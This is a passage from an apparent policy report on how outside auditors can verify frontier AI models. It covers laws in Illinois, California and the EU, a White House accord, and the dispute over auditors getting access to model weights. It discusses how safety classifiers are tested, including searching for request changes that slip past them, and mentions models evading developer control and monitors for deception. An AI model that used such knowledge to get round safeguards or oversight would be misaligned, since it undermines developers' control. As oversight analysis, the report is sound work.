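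The two papers report similar numbers and differ mainly over what counts as survival. An auditor needs to know whether the intervention still has the predicted effect, which a similarity score doesn't measure. Varshney ran 45,000 trials on this question but withheld the rates because nobody had checked the refusal-counting program against human judgement. Until such results exist, the auditor should repeat the important swaps on the copy that users get. Varshney also cites one study in which 4-bit rounding lowered refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality stayed the same, and another which found that further training is a greater risk to probes than rounding.

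If the vendor has substituted another model, the original finding does not apply. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from unofficial resellers, and 45.83% failed a test of the model's identity. One Gemini model answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Such resellers appeared in the code of 187 research papers, so some published safety results may describe a different model from the one they name.

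Copies of an AI system can differ even when its developer runs them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware. During the worst hour of one fault, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers with the wrong configuration.

An auditor who has tested a model's weights already holds the trusted copy that Ventor-QTest requires, so she can use the test to compare that copy with the public service. A match would make substitution less likely but would not prove that the internal steps are the same. With inside access, she can compare the weight files the servers load with the file she tested, and check the logs to see which servers answered users' requests.

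## What audit laws ask an auditor to verify

An outside auditor can test a model's weights or read its server logs only if the developer grants access. Illinois is the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and that California and New York already had similar safety laws without this requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes the change as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification, though the auditor mostly verifies whether a company follows its own safety rules.

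### The companies and risks that Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires any "large frontier developer" to be audited. The term covers a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models currently exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

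The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section mainly requires the developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out its technical and organisational protocols for catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it uses third parties to assess whether those measures work.

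The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
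- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A rule for refusing questions about nerve agents could therefore come within the audit. The nurse's question about painkillers would not.

### What the auditor sees and signs

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may restrict her notes, forbid copying and require her to work on its premises. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" includes the model's weights or activations. It defines "model weight" but uses the term only in provisions about protecting weights from theft or tampering.

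The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with section 10 and explain any material deviations. She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to carry out the framework. Her report describes her methods and the kind of information she reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it. She does not have to certify that a model is safe or that it works internally in any particular way.

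Whether the audit reaches a model's internal routines therefore depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. Compare three invented sentences.

| Sentence in the framework | Evidence that would settle compliance |
|---|---|
| "We test every new model for help with nerve agents before release." | dated test records |
| "Our models refuse requests for help with nerve agents." | behavioural tests |
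| "Our models judge whether a request is harmful before they refuse." | structural tests, plus evidence of what the internal states represent |

Only the third sentence raises a question about the model's internal states. An auditor could then argue that she reasonably needs the weights. The developer might reply that its own test results are enough, and the Act does not settle which of them is right.

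A developer can avoid this dispute by leaving out the third sentence, since the Act doesn't require precise claims about a model's internal steps. Such a claim adds legal risk without legal benefit, because a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or only 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

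The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely relied on a structural test could probably use this exemption even if the test had found something like the false carry step.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Readers might learn that a company "substantially complied" without learning which tests supported this conclusion.

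### One safeguard at three levels of access

The exemption in the refusal rule comes from a real safeguard, Anthropic's restriction on hacking-related work, which combines classifiers with staff who vet applicants for exemptions. What an auditor could certify about this safeguard depends on what the company gives her.

Using only records, the auditor could sample exempt accounts and check that staff had recorded a decision on each vetting criterion before access began. If 57 of 60 files are complete, she can report that number with confidence and name the three exceptions. She can also compare the list of approved customers with the accounts the software actually exempts. The logs would show whether the classifier ran on everyone else's requests, which matters because a documented step may never work, as the Lita audit found. But she could not determine from the records whether the classifier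 blocked the right requests.

She needs behavioural tests for that. She could send the same hacking requests from an ordinary account and an exempt one to see whether the system treats the two accounts differently. She could also estimate how often the classifier fails. If it blocks all 300 harmful requests drawn at random from a large collection, she can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of that collection, because a classifier that missed 1% would block all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). But an attacker doesn't draw requests at random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often someone trying to get past the classifier would succeed.

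With access to the weights, she could also check that the servers load the same classifier file she tested. She could calculate which small changes to a request would most reduce its chance of being blocked, to find weaknesses more efficiently than by guessing. And she could run structural tests to find out whether the classifier responds to harm or only to hacking vocabulary.

The auditor could certify the first result outright, and any harmful request that gets through proves a weakness. The structural result would need much more careful wording. She might write that, on a stated set of requests and under a linear map, a state in this copy affected the output as the documented step predicts, and that an untrained copy and two rival procedures scored much lower. She could not certify from this result alone that the classifier judges harm.

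An Illinois audit would mostly call for the records. It might not cover this safeguard, because the Act's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful oversight, but not a model helping a human hacker. The auditor would have to check whether Anthropic's framework includes the safeguard.

### California regulates the auditors

California took a different approach with two laws that it enacted on 9 September 2026. Neither creates a duty like the one in Illinois.

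From 2029, the text of AB 1405 (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) prohibits anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. Such an audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented" for an AI model that are necessary for a company to comply with state law. This wording fits a vetting process or a separate classifier well, but much less so a routine inside the model's weights, because the routine came from training and nobody implemented it as a control.

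Two of the law's reporting rules would still be useful. An auditor must disclose material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available to her, so if she needed the weights and did not get them, she would have to report it. When she registers, she must also describe the basis for any claim that her methods are accurate, reliable or valid, so a firm that sold structural tests would have to explain why a pass is good evidence.

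SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, and the law expressly says that developers do not have to hire one of these auditors or undergo an audit.

Under an earlier version of SB 813, a commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators dropped this duty. Under the final text, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers existing standards when it decides who qualifies. California will therefore assess auditors' expertise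 but leave the choice of tests largely to them.

### The EU's powers and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the clearest access to the model itself. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. An annex requires the documentation to state what the model is designed to optimise for, which would help an auditor who judges an internal state's mistakes by its function. Under Article 55, providers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

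If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface for sending queries or through other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to include them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 does not require annual audits, so a model could go for years without anyone examining its activations.

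The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for an external auditor but has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a one-page document signed by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies commit to internal controls over their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The external auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, but the accord sets no technical standards for this assessment and names no auditors.

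The phrase "as intended" could cover a lot. If a company intends its monitor to detect deception, an auditor might have to find out what the monitor's internal states represent. But the company decides what it intended, and the accord has no penalty for describing that intent vaguely.

The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit either. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules or guidance in place of its own rules only if the federal ones include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, and the published summaries of the accord mention no incident reporting.

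Two accounts of federal AI policy from October 2026 mention no standard for what an external auditor should test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (26 October 2026) reports that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (30 October 2026) says the group was holding its first meeting that week to discuss how existing laws could apply to AI.

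### The dispute over access to the weights

Casper and colleagues make the main case for internal access. They object to relying on queries, and argue that an auditor with the weights can attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further to reveal abilities that normally stay hidden. They also want auditors to have documents, code and the results of internal evaluations. Most of these benefits don't depend on structural tests. For example, an auditor who uses the weights to find a request that defeats a safeguard has found a real fault, even if she can't say what any internal state represents.

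The objection that the methods are immature has more force against structural tests. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed even the Illinois audit on similar grounds. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes her concern that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) likewise argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

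The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms already have the necessary capabilities. He may be right about most of what the bill requires, since accountants have long checked whether companies follow their own rules. But this experience wouldn't help them choose an alignment map or recognise a parasite feature. If a law required them to certify a model's internal steps today, they might approve matches that untrained models can also produce.

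Cost is harder to judge. BSA (2025), which represents enterprise software companies, opposed the audit regime in an earlier version of AB 1405. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for that version. That estimate covers only running the registration programme and handling complaints, so it can't be used to judge the cost of testing a large model's activations.

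The secrecy objection is that leaked weights would give away the company's most valuable product and let others remove its safeguards. The Illinois General Assembly recognised the general concern by allowing developers to require that auditors work on the developers' premises and to control what the auditors copy. The same arrangement could work for weights. An auditor can run swaps on the developer's computers and leave with only the scores, although the developer's staff would know which requests the auditor used.

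The arguments that the methods are immature are a good reason not to require a verdict on a model's internal steps. They are a weaker reason to refuse the auditor access to the weights, because the auditor could use them to look for faults and could report the results of any structural tests along with their limits. A law could require access where a developer makes a claim about internal steps, and still allow the auditor to report that the evidence is inconclusive.
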